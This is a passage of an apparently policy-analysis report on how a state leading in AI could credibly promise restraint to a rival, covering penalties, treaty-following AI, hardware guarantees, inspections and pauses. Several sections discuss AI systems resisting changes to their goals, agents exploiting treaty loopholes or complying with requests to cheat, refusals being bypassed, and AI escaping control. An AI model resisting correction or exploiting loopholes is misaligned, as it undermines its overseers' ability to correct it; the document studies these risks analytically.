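Quek found in experiments that all four kinds of cost can make a signal more credible if they are high enough. But his theory is mainly about threats. A state that cares about a dispute gains more from being believed than one that is bluffing, so its willingness to bear the cost is some evidence of its resolve. With promises of restraint, however, a state that is lying gains the most from being believed.

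Quek also found that reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. That finding may be better evidence of how people react to such signals than of what a state with overwhelming power would do.

### How large the penalty must be

Tying hands instead changes the leading state's choice in the third step. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 100 or more, domination is no longer worthwhile even for an aggressive state. Both kinds of state will then make the promise and keep it, so the rival still can't tell which kind it faces but no longer needs to.

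Breaking a public promise usually damages a country's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this penalty would be large enough to deter a dominant country. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments normally punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant country might no longer need their cooperation. It would still lose something by becoming a hated tyrant instead of an admired and prosperous power, but probably not enough to make it keep its promise.

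A reducible cost has the same threshold. The leading state would have to deposit something it values at 100 or more, which it would get back only by keeping its promise. This doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments being willing to punish the state. But in the model, the state also loses its deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so a deposit of 100 would raise the cost of a war from 30 to 130.

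The rival may want to know what kind of state it faces, not just that the state will behave. In the basic game, no penalty can reveal this, because an aggressive state can always make the promise and keep it. Doing so gives it a payoff of 0, which it prefers to the payoff of -30 it would get from war.

The two kinds of state will act differently only if the aggressive one would rather fight than leave its power unused. It might prefer war if it expected the rival to build its own superintelligence and catch up. Leaving its power unused must then be at least as bad for it as war, which is a loss of 30. The penalty for domination must also be at least 130, so that the state is no better off than in war even after gaining 100 from domination.

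The table shows the choices of an aggressive state that would lose 40 by leaving its power unused.

| Penalty | Promise, then break it | Promise and keep it | Refuse and face war | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | +10 | −40 | −30 | Breaks its promise |
| 110 | −10 | −40 | −30 | Breaks its promise |
| 130 | −30 | −40 | −30 | Indifferent between breaking it and refusing |
| 135 | −35 | −40 | −30 | Refuses to promise |

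A penalty of 110 for breaking the promise would not restrain an aggressive state that dislikes leaving its power unused, though it would restrain one that didn't mind. If the penalty is 135, the state refuses to make the promise. The rival infers from the refusal that the state is aggressive, and attacks. A signal that reveals the leading state's motives therefore prevents war only if those motives are good.

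### When aims can change

So far the leading state's motives have stayed the same throughout the game. Now suppose there is a chance p that a restrained state turns aggressive before the third step and then uses its power. Waiting costs the rival 300 × p on average, so it will hold back only if p is 10 percent or less, even if it is certain that the present government is sincere. Patell and Guest's general condition is

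p ≤ c ÷ V

where c is the cost of war and V is what the rival would lose if the leading state dominated it. If domination would cost the rival 1,000, the limit falls to 3 percent. Small risks also add up. A 4 percent chance each year that the leading state turns aggressive would exceed the 10 percent limit within three years.

A change of government matters most for promises that depend on good intentions, because a large enough penalty would restrain whoever was in charge. But a penalty that is large enough to restrain one government can be too small for the next. For example, a penalty of 100 will not stop new leaders who value domination at 200.

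Patell and Guest see regular diplomacy as a partial remedy. Private assurances require no sacrifice, so they are weak evidence, but officials who keep meeting their counterparts can show that their aims have not changed. These meetings also give the leading state a chance to find out, before the rival decides to attack, whether the rival believes its promises.

### Rules written into AI systems

The leading state could also try to make it impossible to trample its rival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Its AI systems might be unable to design decisive weapons or cripple another country's infrastructure, or they might be able to but refuse, even on the government's orders. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would have no reason to fear domination, whatever the leading state's motives.

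A government could begin with the model specification, the document that sets out how a developer's AI should behave. The United States has already pledged, in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué with China, to respect other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write the same principle into their specifications and train their models to follow it. The government could make the rule harder to remove by requiring a public process for any change, auditing every removal and limiting access to models without the rule. A plan to violate another country's sovereignty would then take longer and involve more people who might object or leak it.

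Such rules are more useful as a signal than as a guarantee, because developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Users often find ways around a refusal, and anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusal away with little compute. The rival would therefore have to check the model in use, not just the one its inspectors approved. It would also have to be sure that the leading state had no secret models.

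An AI that never helps anyone attack another country could still help invent things that people turn into weapons. To prevent that, the leading state would have to forbid its AI from doing a lot of useful science.

The hardest problem is that an AI system that refuses to help use power against a rival might still help build a successor that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each AI could refuse to work on a successor unless it had the same rule. For this to work, the rule would have to survive many generations of AI, each more capable than the last. The AI systems would also have to resist changes to their goals, which could stop developers from correcting a mistake. The same method could also lock in a harmful rule.

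### AI that follows treaties

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, would tie AI systems to a text that the two governments have negotiated. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions unless they would break a particular treaty. The treaty might forbid it to infiltrate the rival's most important networks, attack its infrastructure or support a coup. One way to build such an agent is to have it reason about the law before it acts:

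1. The agent looks for parts of the treaty that its goal or planned action might breach.
2. It works out what those parts mean. If the text is unclear, it can consult the rulings of a tribunal that the states have set up.
3. It estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty.
4. If the likelihood is above an agreed level, it refuses, and it may suggest a lawful alternative.

Maas and Olasunkanmi argue for AI agents designed to follow treaties because an ordinary agent loyal to its government might break a treaty whenever that seemed to help, even without an order. The rival could not tell such an act from a deliberate attack and would probably assume it was one. A government that meant to keep the treaty would then struggle to prove it.

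Replacing officials with ordinary AI agents also removes some of what now discourages governments from cheating. A human official may have moral objections, leak the plan to a newspaper, or fear prosecution and foreign sanctions. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

Current models know a good deal of international law. In the Jessup competition, law students argue an imaginary case before an international court. In an experiment at the 2025 competition, judges gave average to superior scores to AI-written arguments submitted anonymously, although they found the legal analysis weaker than the writing.

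But an agent's explanation may not show how it reached its conclusion. In another experiment, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law and gave plausible answers, but had not used that method to reach them. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticizes the proposal for paying too little attention to the probabilistic nature of the underlying models, which may not apply a rule the same way every time.

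A loyal agent may also look for loopholes. It could argue that only states can sign treaties, so the treaty does not bind it. The states could prevent this by naming their AI agents in the text and accepting responsibility for what the agents do. Ambiguous clauses would be harder to deal with, because each government would want its agents to choose the interpretation that favored its side, as its human lawyers do now. A team of agents could also break the treaty together while each one judged its own part to be lawful.

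To check compliance, the rival could compare the model running in a data center with an approved version. It could also have an independent AI audit a random sample of the agent's legal decisions or look for unexplained energy use that might indicate hidden reasoning. These checks would not reveal agents in secret data centers or agents that a private company ran on the government's behalf.

Maas and Olasunkanmi also consider requiring agents that do AI research to ensure that every successor follows the treaty. But such agents would need so much access and authority that governments might refuse to grant it, and a misaligned agent could abuse it. In 2025, Maas and Olasunkanmi judged that existing agents were probably still too unreliable for the system as a whole.

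Treaty-following AI would help most against violations that nobody ordered or that a government hoped to deny. It would help much less against a government determined to dominate, which could switch to other agents.

### Hardware that blocks certain uses

The two states could build restrictions into AI chips to stop a government from switching to unrestricted AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each chip, in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could report how the chip's owner uses it, or enforce rules about its use. The power to change the rules could belong to the owner or to several states acting together.

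Chips that enforce the rules give the rival more assurance than chips that only report how they are used. The leading state can stop the reports and break its promise at any moment, but chips that enforce the rules will not run forbidden work, even if the state smuggles them into a secret data center.

Chips cannot easily detect what their computations are for, though. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a chip may not even be able to detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. In a war, the leading state might also replace the restricted chips in its weapons with ordinary ones. The rival would have to verify, without learning too much about how the weapons worked, that the chips could not be replaced.

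Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that the hardware could support. In a "balance of power guarantee", the leading state agrees not to get too far ahead, for example by accepting caps on compute. In a "sovereignty guarantee", it may pull ahead but promises not to threaten other states' security, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Leading states would much prefer the second, because it would let them keep most of the benefits of AI.

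Unforeseen weapons give the rival a good reason to resist a sovereignty guarantee. The two states can ban technologies that they already know would weaken nuclear deterrence, such as advanced missile defenses, but they can't list weapons that nobody has thought of. To find those, the rival would have to monitor all of the leading state's research. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the rival would be far behind in technology and wealth, and less able to demand a new agreement. It may therefore do better to press for a balance of power while it still has leverage.

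The hardware is also not ready. In 2025 its designers thought that it might take several years to develop, and that early versions might have weaker security and support only simpler rules.

### Assets and chips held abroad

The most direct way to create a reducible cost would be a deposit abroad. The leading state would give money or other assets to an independent third party and lose them if it broke its promise. In principle, the deposit could be as large as what the state would expect to gain by breaking the promise.

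The two states would have to agree on when to return the deposit. If the leading state got it back after ten years, it could behave well until then and attack afterward. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that the leading state can use without taking it back. It could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The AI Futures Project's Plan A similarly puts data centers within the other side's reach.

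Patell and Guest suggest keeping the deposit from becoming trivial by increasing it as the American economy grows, or by depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artifacts. But a government that wanted to rule the world seems very unlikely to give up that plan to save its artifacts.

A dominant state might also use force to take back the chips it had deposited with the host country. The host would have to destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the dominant state would need to strike both countries at once. That would make overpowering the rival harder, but perhaps not much harder for a state with a decisive advantage.

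The rival would need to know how many chips the leading state had kept at home. If half were abroad, seizing them would still leave the leading state with the other half. The leading state might also use the chips abroad to design better ones and then build those at home, which would make the deposit a weaker guarantee each year. And the rival would have to trust the host to seize the chips, knowing that the host would then face a very powerful and angry country.

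### Weapons that fire only in defense

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in an attack. For example, a missile might launch only after its sensors confirmed that an enemy had attacked first. The leading state could then build powerful weapons with AI and still be unable to use them for a first strike, meaning a surprise attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate.

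The permissive action links on American nuclear weapons show that a lock can prevent unauthorized people from using a weapon, but a lock on an active shield would have to stop the government that owned the shield.

The rival would need to check that each weapon had the claimed limits, that nobody could remove them and that the leading state was not building other weapons without them. Defensive weapons would also have to make up most of the leading state's arsenal, because a hundred defensive missiles would not reassure the rival much if the state also had a thousand ordinary ones.

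Both sides would have reasons to fool the sensors. The owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each government would favor conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. The two sides might also disagree about what counts as defense. Aarne and Petrie ask whether a strike on an enemy's missiles inside the enemy's own territory would qualify.

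A simpler limit might be more reliable. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace. The missile would only have to determine where it was, not who had started a war. But the rival could then attack without fearing those missiles, so a leading state that relied on them for deterrence would be unlikely to accept the limit.

### Automatic penalties

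The leading state could instead arrange for its own assets to shut down if it attacked first. For example, a switch might cut power to its military data centers once sensors detected a first strike. Because the shutdown would be automatic, nobody would have to decide whether to punish a country that had become too powerful to confront.

The closest precedent Patell and Guest find is the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear program. If a party to the nuclear deal reported a serious violation, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member could not use it to protect Iran from the sanctions. But states still had to apply the sanctions, whereas the switch would act automatically.

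A false alarm could be disastrous. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that simple automatic devices are easy for outsiders to understand but respond badly to events their designers did not foresee. Unusual weather has contributed to near-launches of nuclear weapons. An enemy might also fake evidence of an American first strike to shut down American defenses. If the United States added a way to cancel the shutdown, it could also use that to escape punishment for a real first strike.

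Successor systems are also a problem, since the leading state could build new AI and weapons with no switch. Patell and Guest suggest that building them could trigger the shutdown, but something would have to detect the work first. Until then, the penalty would apply only to assets that the leading state was about to replace.

### Personnel and war powers

The United States could take less dramatic measures through its laws and institutions, without new technology. For example, the president could appoint military and political leaders who have shown respect for other countries' sovereignty. But foreign governments may know little about these leaders, who could also change their minds or lose their jobs.

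Congress could make it harder for a president to use a decisive advantage without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without authorization must report to Congress within 48 hours and generally stop within 60 days. US administrations have found ways around these limits. The Obama administration argued that the 2011 air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and the Trump administration said that it did not need approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program.

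AI could create larger gaps in the law. A 2014 bill that never passed would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict. The bill defined this as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by autonomous weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon.

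A president could also act in secret. The law requires the president to notify Congress's intelligence committees of covert actions, but in extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, or can delay telling anyone. Patell and Guest suggest replacing the vague requirement to report "in a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline, and involving more committees when a covert action might amount to using force.

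Another proposal is closer oversight of special access programs, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons. Congress could require the Pentagon to inform more than a few committee leaders and staff about weapons developed with AI. But such a rule might lead the rival to think those weapons were coming and alarm it further.

A rival can easily verify that these measures are in place, because laws and appointments are mostly public, but it can't verify that a future president will obey the law or that Congress would object to a move that benefited the United States. The measures' main effect would be to let more people object before an attack, which offers some protection if a president's aims suddenly change.

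### What restraint can achieve

Patell and Guest think restraint would be difficult to make credible in the hardest case, though perhaps not impossible if the United States combined many measures and solved some of the technical problems. They consider the United States very unlikely to accept the more radical measures today, and they don't claim that it should.

Reassurance seems more achievable when the rival doubts that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the rival will hold back if it thinks the chance of being dominated is no more than 10 percent. It sees a 40 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get one, or 20 percent overall. The United States then has to convince the rival only that the chance of its using the advantage to dominate the rival is no more than 50 percent. If the rival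 were certain that the United States would get the advantage, that chance would have to be no more than 10 percent.

The rival might also expect the advantage to be temporary. Restraint would then have to last only until the rival caught up, so a lock that would fail after ten years could still be useful.

American leaders' statements can weaken these doubts. *AI and Grand Strategy* (Lonergan and Jensen, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that also argues for restraint, quotes the second Trump administration's claim that AI "will decide the future of military power". A rival that takes this claim literally will think a decisive advantage more likely and will need stronger assurances.

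### Whether restraint concedes too much

Some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, describes China as revisionist, meaning it wants to overturn the existing order. The institute dismisses as unsupported the Pentagon's claim that the United States can have a "decent peace" that China can also accept. On this view, limiting how the United States can use its power would help a country that does not intend to restrain itself.

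Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making a very destructive war less likely. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of trying to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war. The United States would also keep its ability to defend itself and give up only the option of destroying or subjugating its rivals.

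In their game, how much the leading state gives up by binding itself depends on what it wants. A restrained state would never have used the power, so it loses nothing and avoids a possible war. An aggressive state gives up a gain of 100 to avoid a loss of 30, so it would willingly bind itself only if it thought the chance of an attack was above about 77 percent. China therefore has some reason to worry if an American government refuses to bind itself because it thinks it would give up too much.

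The objection is stronger once side effects are considered. China could put pressure on a country that hosts the chips, and a weapon that waits for proof of an attack may respond too late, so these measures could weaken the United States even in a war that China started. Patell and Guest also worry that once the United States can make binding commitments about its AI, rivals may threaten to attack unless it makes more commitments. A demand to respect sovereignty may be reasonable, but a rival could then ask for a veto over American alliances.

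## Assurances that ease one fear and deepen the other

If the United States proved to China that the most advanced American AI always obeys its operators, a Chinese scientist who feared that the AI would escape could relax a little. But a Chinese general who feared American dominance would worry more, because Washington could count on an obedient system in a conflict.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI far more capable than humans is dangerous if it pursues goals its makers did not intend, but also if it faithfully serves people who want to dominate others. Those people would need a system that did what they told it to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss misuse in general, not rival states, but they point out that, in principle, aligning an AI with one group increases the risk of misuse only for people outside that group, which would include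 a rival government.

The earlier formula for a rival's expected harm, (1 − p) × W + p × C, includes both effects. Suppose the winner takes all, so that W is 1, and the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is 5. If better safety methods cut the chance of escape, p, from 30 to 5 percent, the expected harm from loss of control falls from 1.5 to 0.25, while the expected harm from dominance rises from 0.70 to 0.95. The total falls from 2.2 to 1.2, so the rival is better off. For a rival that thought an escape would do only limited damage, with C at 0.5, the total would rise from 0.85 to about 0.98.

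Safety can also determine whether the leading state builds the system at all. In an earlier example, that state would go ahead only if the risk was below one in three. At a risk of 40 percent it would hold back, and the rival would have nothing to fear from the project. If a breakthrough cut the risk to 5 percent, the state would build the system, and even a rival that mainly feared an escape would be worse off.

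Proving that an AI is obedient doesn't make it more obedient, so if the system already works, keeping the proof secret would leave the rival just as exposed. But Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could control a powerful system, as Mueller suggested, and the proof would remove that doubt, which may be one of their reasons for not attacking.

An AI that follows whatever instructions it receives is easy to correct but also easy to misuse. Giving it fixed preferences makes it harder to misuse, but any mistake in those preferences is then harder to fix. An AI that refused to attack other countries, even on its own government's orders, might therefore ease the fear of dominance and deepen the fear of loss of control.

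Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think research on robustness may avoid the conflict. Such research aims to keep an AI's behavior stable when someone tries to trick it, without giving anyone finer control over its goals. Robustness probably works better against criminals than between states, because a rival would also find a robust military AI harder to fool.

### A pause can preserve a lead

A leading state that is 12 months ahead could stop for nine months to work on safety. If the rival keeps working without slowing down, the lead shrinks to three months. If both stop for those nine months, the lead is still 12 months when they start again.

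A joint pause eases the fear of loss of control, but a rival that was catching up may see the pause as a way to keep it behind. If the leading state was pulling away, perhaps because its AI was speeding up its research, the rival gains from the pause. The rival would gain much less if the pause began just after the leading state had fully automated its AI research, because that state could pull away within weeks of resuming.

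Some Americans want a lead so that they can pause without falling behind. Rendall and colleagues discuss the argument of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to work on safety. They object that he assumes both that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack and that Washington would make safety a priority when the time came. His plan also requires the United States to build the lead that alarms China before it can use any of that lead for safety work.

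Even a joint pause might prolong a dangerous period. In her chapter of a volume written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long stretch in which states can't tell how capable their rivals' AI is. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that the pace itself is the problem, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. If both are partly right, a pause needs enough openness that neither side has to guess what the other is doing in secret.

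### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Joint safety research can reassure a rival, but some of it also makes AI more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a safety technique that also improves performance.

The leading state can gain more from such a discovery even if both states receive it on the same day. If the leading state has 100 units of compute and the rival has 7, a method that gets 20 percent more out of every chip gives the leading state the equivalent of 20 extra units and the rival 1.4.

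Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of such cooperation. It could advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a participant the chance to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They then compare four areas of research.

They see more risk in shared infrastructure and in methods for testing models. A jointly owned computer cluster could train dangerous systems as well as study them. To measure the most a model can do, testers need techniques for getting its best performance, which developers can also use to improve their products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tests, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models.

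Bucknall and colleagues consider verification tools and shared protocols less risky. A tool that confirms how much compute a training run used reveals almost nothing about how to build a better model. One country could hide a flaw in the tool that let it fake compliance, but to guard against this, the two could develop the tool in public and pay outsiders to look for flaws. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know, though governments sometimes push for standards that favor their own companies.

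Such cooperation would build on existing ties. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. But the least risky work is also the least reassuring at first. An agreed definition of an incident doesn't make an AI easier to control, and a verification tool reassures nobody until a government lets inspectors use it.

### Inspections that reveal too much

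Inspectors who can see whether a state is keeping an agreement can usually see other things too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, inspections must detect cheating reliably enough to deter it. They must also reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own arms.

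Inspections must have a high enough chance of detecting violations to deter cheating, but that chance can't be so high that the inspections expose secrets. If China needed a 70 percent chance of catching a forbidden training run, but any inspections with more than a 50 percent chance would expose too much about American defenses, no level of inspection would satisfy both countries. If better tools raised the maximum to 80 percent, the two countries could agree on any level from 70 to 80 percent.

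Iraq shows what can happen when openness and security conflict. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction involved his palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs and also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was still hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe the war would not have happened without this conflict.

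An inspection can also undermine an assurance given to someone else. The great powers that limited battleships between the world wars never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Britain resisted the inspections that such limits would have required, and the head of its navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and France would have had less reason to believe that promise if it had seen how few weapons Britain had.

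The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories, so the two countries settled for narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose for AI would work on the same principle.

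If inspections were mutual, a rival that feared dominance would have to worry about ending up like Iraq. Chinese inspectors might learn that American AI was safe, while American inspectors learned where China's AI programs and military networks were weakest. A leading state that could already exploit weaknesses quickly would gain more from this exchange.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian and military uses affect the chances of cooperation. The most important factors are whether outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access when the two versions look alike, and they come across more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated.

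In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian systems can easily be put to military use and inspections could reveal too much. A network of farm drones, for example, could become a military scouting network with small changes. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors who examined a country's main AI models and data might learn about its whole economy and army.

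Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They expect that a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see, and that nothing in the economy would depend on the system before it was built. States could also keep these sites separate from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many places, would weaken their case. Faster algorithmic progress has since weakened it, and satellites still can't show what a data center is training.

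Vaynman and Volpe would make military uses of AI easier to recognize instead of trying to control AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would put digital marks in military AI, run it on separate chips and networks, and design it so people could follow its reasoning. They would audit one another and apply stricter rules to outsiders. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on rules for nuclear exports and kept India from buying sensitive technology until 2008. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets.

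A rival inside the cartel would know more about the leading state's weapons, but rivals outside it would now have reason to fear domination by the whole group. The cartel would also do little to prevent loss of control, because a civilian system could escape as easily as a military one.

Vaynman and Volpe also say the proposal could work only if cheating brought limited gains and if being first to develop human-level AI did not give one state a massive advantage over its adversaries. A rival that fears a decisive strategic advantage doesn't believe this. The cartel could therefore help keep ordinary military competition stable, but it would fail in the case such a rival fears most.

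### Spreading AI to restore a balance

A leading state could ease the fear of dominance by giving its rival chips or models, but then more projects could lose control of their AI. If each project independently has a 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two projects and about 41 percent with five.

Whether the rival should welcome the trade depends on how bad it thinks an escape would be. Suppose that giving it an equal project would cut the winner's advantage, W, from 1 to 0.2, and let C be the harm from an escape. The rival's expected harm would change from 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × C to 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.19 × C, which is lower only if C is below about 8.2. A government that thinks an escape would be ten times as bad as losing the benefits of a safe victory would therefore be better off without the equal project.

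The risks may not be equal. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several developers determines what happens to everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working toward human-level AI, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, publishing a model's weights carries the most risk of misuse.

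Sharing a finished model need not add another AI project, though. A rival that received a carefully tested system might cancel a riskier one of its own. The leading state would have to trust the rival not to retrain the model, and the rival would have to accept a system that would soon be outdated. Sharing chips lacks this advantage because the rival could use them to train whatever it liked.

Better security has the opposite effects. If the leading state protects its models from theft, fewer people can run or alter them, which lowers the risk of an escape. But Katzke and Futerman point out that if China can steal American research, the United States gains little by racing ahead, and if China can't, it loses a way to keep up and has more reason to attack.

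### How the dangers of a race combine

A rival that thinks it can win the AI race has less reason to attack. But Katzke and Futerman argue that China would believe it could win only if the race were so close that both countries put almost all their AI resources into winning. Neither would then have time for safety. Keeping the rivals level can therefore ease the fear of dominance but increase the risk of losing control.

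They see three dangers that a country would have to survive, one after another, to win. Its rivals might attack before it finished. It might then lose control of the system it had built. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to take over the country, which in the American case would destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. For example, if a country had an 80 percent chance of surviving each danger, it would have only a 51 percent chance of surviving all three.

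The dangers also make one another worse. The belief that superintelligence would defeat any army justifies the race, but it also gives rivals a reason to attack, and if it is true, an AI's escape would be more catastrophic. An AI could gain such an advantage only if it improved very quickly, which would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. The danger of a takeover at home matters abroad too, because a rival that trusts an elected American government might still fear whoever ended up controlling the AI.

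Even so, fear can make racing seem reasonable. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An assurance that cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent would change its decision.

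Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each country would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If q is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 10q and racing has one of 1 + q. Holding back is the better choice if q is above about 11 percent, so even poor verification might be enough.

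This hopeful result depends on the low value of racing alone. A country that valued it at 12 would race whatever the other did. The leading state is most likely to think this way, because it expects to finish first and may believe it can handle the risks. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strongest for two countries that are close together and equally afraid of losing control.

### Effects of the main assurances

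The entries in the table apply when the leading state keeps its word and the rival knows it. "Worsens" means the assurance gives a rival with that fear more reason to worry.

| Assurance | Fear of dominance | Fear of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the AI obeys its operators | Worsens: a more reliable weapon | Eases: escape is less likely |
| Promise not to dominate | Eases: but only while it lasts | Neutral: cannot bind a disobedient AI |
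| AI that refuses to attack, even on orders | Eases: the government loses a weapon | Worsens: may also resist correction |
| Pause by both states | Worsens: preserves the lead, if the rival was catching up | Eases: more time for safety |
| Pause by the leading state alone | Eases: the rival can catch up | Eases: more time for safety |
| Joint research that improves AI | Worsens: the leader has more chips to use it on | Eases: better methods of control |
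| Joint work on verification tools | Eases: limits depend on them | Eases: safety checks depend on them |
| Mutual inspection | Worsens: can expose the rival's defenses | Eases: reveals unsafe practices |
| Deep, equal cap on compute | Eases: removes most of the lead | Eases: dangerous systems take longer |
| Yearly payments | Eases: but the leader can stop them | Neutral: the AI is no safer |
| Chips or model weights | Eases: the rival keeps pace | Worsens: more projects can fail |
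| Tighter security around models | Worsens: harder to catch up by theft | Eases: fewer copies to lose |
| One joint project | Eases: the rival has a vote | Eases: fewer projects can fail |
| Data centers left open to sabotage | Eases: the rival can stop the project | Eases: the rival can stop a dangerous run |

### Assurances that seem to help with both fears

In theory, five of these assurances ease both fears. A unilateral pause by the leading state eases them only temporarily. Once its lead has shrunk from 12 months to three, it has little time to fix any safety problem it discovers later, and both countries are in the close race that Katzke and Futerman warn about. The pause works better if the rival agrees to stop when it catches up.

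A single joint project would end the race if all other projects stopped. But a rival that feared seizure of the project would want each country to keep a copy of the model and half the computers. If the countries then quarreled, they would have two superintelligence projects starting from the same point. A joint project would also give its managers great power, which they could use against both countries.

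Leaving data centers open to sabotage lets a rival act on either fear. It also helps other attackers and thieves, and a thief could start another project. A clumsy attack might disable the systems that monitor a dangerous AI while leaving the AI running somewhere else. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. That would be hard to arrange because American AI is spread over so many sites and companies.

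A deep, equal cap on compute passes the test better. It reduces the leader's advantage and slows the arrival of systems that nobody can control, without giving anyone a new weapon. But better algorithms erode the cap, and inspectors have to enforce it, which brings back Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The leading state would also give up far more than its rival.

Joint work on verification tools has the fewest side effects, and neither state has to give up its AI to begin. It could widen the range of inspections that both can accept, which would make a cap easier to enforce and mutual inspection less threatening. But a leading state could take part for years, sincerely or not, while still building the system its rival fears.

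## Which fear drives the United States and China

A leading state that picks the wrong assurance can make its rival more afraid, so Washington has good reason to find out what Beijing fears. Beijing also needs to know what Washington fears, because American officials worry about Chinese AI even though the United States is ahead. Leaders of both countries have talked about AI often since 2024, but their words and actions don't always suggest the same fear.

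### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American technical experts wanted to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese diplomats wanted export controls lifted. Singer writes that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI". That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But no second round of AI talks took place after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

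When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of powerful models. Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the leaders had discussed chips. Trump first said the subject "didn't come up" and then said it did.

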